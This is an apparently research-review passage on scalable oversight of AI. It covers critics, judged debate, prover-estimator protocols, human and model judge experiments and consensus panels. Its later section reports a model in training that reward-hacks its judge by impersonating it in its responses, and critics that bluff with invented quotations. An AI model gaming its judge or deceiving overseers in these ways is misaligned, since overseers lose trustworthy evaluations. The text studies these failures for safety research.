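| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
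| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. These two differences occurred together, so the experiment can't show which one matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

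In the successful pairs, the critic mainly helped judges reject wrong answers, which they accepted 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds had no measurable benefit. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not help judges as much on the programming problems, so extra text and computation alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

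In programming problems and logic puzzles, a judge can often verify an objection, for example by tracing what a program does with one input. The result on these tasks may not carry over to a research plan or a forecast, where an objection can be as hard to assess as the original work.

### Why a lie might be harder to defend than to refute

Judged debate extends the critic's role by letting the criticised system reply, the critic answer, and so on. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

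They illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every advantage of both places, because each debater points out the worst flaw in the other's suggestion. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses because she has abandoned her answer, whereas multi-agent debate is meant to get agents to switch to better answers.

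Both debaters may defend the same answer from the start, and neither has to lie. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. If that is true, honesty is a debater's best strategy, since an opponent can expose any falsehood. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have to establish whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

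They supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge can carry out only calculations whose length grows as a fixed power of the size of the question. Alone, the judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one system offers a solution for the judge to check, they can solve those in the larger class NP. If the opponent can reply, the answer is yes when Alice has a statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y*:

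there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge accepts (*q*, *x*, *y*)

where *q* is the question. When the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can convince this limited judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. That class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the solution takes an enormous amount of time.

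Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰. She must also state how many lie in each half of that range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then splits that half, and they continue. After 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one prime check instead of about a million prime checks.

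Irving and colleagues also tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. A program trained to recognise digits from six randomly chosen pixels was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole picture, one honest and one lying, then took turns revealing pixels to it. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the program's accuracy was 48.2% and the honest debater won 85.2% of the time.

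For these results, the liar had to commit to a particular wrong digit before revealing any pixels. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The game also favoured honesty because neither debater could lie about a pixel's colour.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether models in real conversations persuade people more easily of true claims than of false ones. When people were unsure of their answer, models were equally persuasive arguing for either. Models were less successful at arguing for a falsehood only when people were already confident in the truth, but supervisors mostly need help with questions they are unsure about. However, persuading someone in a conversation is easier than winning a debate, where an opponent can attack the lie, so the finding does not refute the central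 claim about debate.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In the prime-counting example, Bob can point to the false half only if he knows which half is false. The original theory assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could check, which may be very long.

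Shorter debates that examine only part of an argument face a problem called obfuscation. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. The honest opponent may know the argument has a flaw but be unable to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that this had happened in earlier experiments.

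In their solution, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and her opponent Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has written a program with a bug that neither of them can find, Bob can give low probabilities to her claims about the program. Alice can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable, so Bob wins without finding the bug.

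Under certain assumptions, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent steps, all of them true. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99%, the conclusion gets only 37%, and the prover may struggle to show that 99% is too low. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

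A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the search for protocols with provable guarantees. These proofs describe what well-chosen strategies can achieve when the judge answers simple questions reliably. Experiments are needed to show whether real models learn such strategies and whether real judges are reliable enough.

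### Experiments with human and model judges

Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had two models argue for opposing answers to questions about a passage the judge could not see. They repeated debates with the answers swapped so that neither position had an advantage. Debate helped both people and weaker models judge correctly, and selecting more persuasive arguments improved the judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage, so part of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

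Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their tasks included mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, and in many of them the judge could see everything the debaters saw. They also had the judge answer without help. On tasks with no hidden information, debate did not consistently beat the unaided judge, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

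People may also begin with false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three short turns each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The table compares people with several models whose prompts gave them no particular belief.

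| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The models probably knew many of the facts already, which left less room for improvement than in Khan and colleagues' experiment with hidden passages.

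The improvement for people is smaller than it looks, because with two options, a group that starts at 41% would reach about 50% by guessing at random. People who heard a single consultant went from 51% to 49%, so the two groups finished nine points apart. With roughly a hundred people or fewer in each group, that gap could be due to chance. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help.

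### Several judges instead of one

Irving and colleagues had worried that judges would believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy. Carro and colleagues tested this by grouping their human judges' answers after the debate. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%, compared with about 61% for individual judges. In a separate condition, small groups of judges discussed the debate. They were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it, so discussion did not improve their accuracy.

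The researchers wrote opposing beliefs into the prompts of the model judges. In half the tests, a majority of the panel received the true belief, and in the other half, a minority did. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels in which most judges had started with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

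Judges in the minority were much more likely to switch than those in the majority, even when the minority was right. In three-judge panels of the same model, without a consensus requirement, minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the assumption that lies are harder to defend, but the models may have followed the false beliefs in their prompts more firmly.

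In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, the pattern reversed. Minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the use of different models may not fully explain the reversal. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with mixed panels, so it is unclear whether discussion would be more accurate than a vote by the same judges.

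### When consensus becomes a training signal

A wrong verdict does more damage when developers use it to train a model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model judges another's answers, and its verdicts determine which answers earn a reward. A panel of models can replace the single judge, on the theory that several opinions are more reliable than one.

That theory fails on questions that the panel's members are all likely to get wrong. By the voting arithmetic given earlier, if each copy of a model has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer to a two-option question, a majority of five copies will reward the wrong answer 68% of the time. A larger panel will do so more often.

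If training lowers the model's own chance of being right to 30% and developers build the next panel from the trained model, five copies will reward the wrong answer 84% of the time. The chance that two copies agree will have risen from 52% to 58%, and a developer without an answer key could mistake that for progress. Discussion might not help, because when nearly all the members make the same mistake, there may be nobody to correct it. Debate was also an unreliable source of labels in the preference test in *Debate or Vote*, where it matched people's choices only 54% of the time.

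*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the reward was the share of votes in the model's favour. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to evaluate the results.

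As training continued, the reward rose while accuracy fell because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a failure called reward hacking. For example, by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the model's responses contained comments that impersonated the judge. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Averaging eight of the judge's votes reduces random variation but doesn't remove the mistakes the judge makes every time. The experiment did not test a panel of different models, which might be harder to fool. But a model in training could still learn to exploit any weakness most of the panel shared.

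Adding a trained critic made the judge harder to exploit. The critic read each solution, and its reward was the share of votes against that solution. The table shows each method's best accuracy on problems held out of training.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Once accuracy peaked, it stayed near that level with the critic but declined with the judge alone. This difference matters more than the two-point gain because developers can't see when accuracy peaks on tasks without an answer key, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

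Kenton and colleagues also let the first model reply to the critic. The reply gave no advantage with the standard judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. With the weaker judge, one critique was better than none, and a critique with a reply was better still, nearly matching the accuracy of the standard judge with one critique.

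The extra round did not make the arguments more honest. With the weaker judge, the critic often bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the other model had misread the problem. The first model used bold text, capital letters and accusations in its replies. In early trials without word limits, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. They also found that a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict learned only slowly. Persuading this judge of the truth was harder than the central claim of judged debate suggests.

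Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they measured verdicts on finished answers, while Kenton and colleagues measured what a model learned from the verdicts. Both studies used tasks with checkable answers. These experiments did not test whether critics protect training on tasks without such answers, where a plausible objection is harder to tell from a sound one.

### Evidence for each part of a protocol

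Supervisors can combine features of Delphi, multi-agent debate and judged debate, but most of the evidence for these features comes from tasks with known answers. The table lists that general evidence separately from tests on oversight tasks.

| Feature | General support | Support on oversight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed first answers | People and models. Writing estimates before talking helped people, and models' first-round votes often match or beat debate. | Limited. Committing to an answer in advance made lying harder in the digit game of Irving and colleagues. |
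| Anonymity | Models, for reducing deference but not for improving accuracy. Experiments on people have not isolated a clear benefit. | Missing. Lorenz and Fritz hid identities but did not compare this with revealing them. |
| Reasons | People and models, with mixed results. Reasons should help most when readers can check them. | Models, on checkable tasks. A critique helped three of the five judges tested by Elasky and colleagues. Missing for tasks that are hard to check. |
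| Varied models | Models. Mixed groups improve on their members' average but often not on their best member. | Models. Discussion helped the mixed seven-judge panels of Carro and colleagues, which also had varied personas. |
| Stopping rule | People and models, weakly. Gains after the first exchange are usually small. | Models. Rebuttals did not change verdicts on finished answers, but a reply helped a weakened judge in the training experiment of Kenton and colleagues. |
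| Recorded dissent | Models. Records of debates helped to identify some correct minorities. For people, it is recommended practice without a test of accuracy. | Missing, apart from single cases such as the ransom question. |
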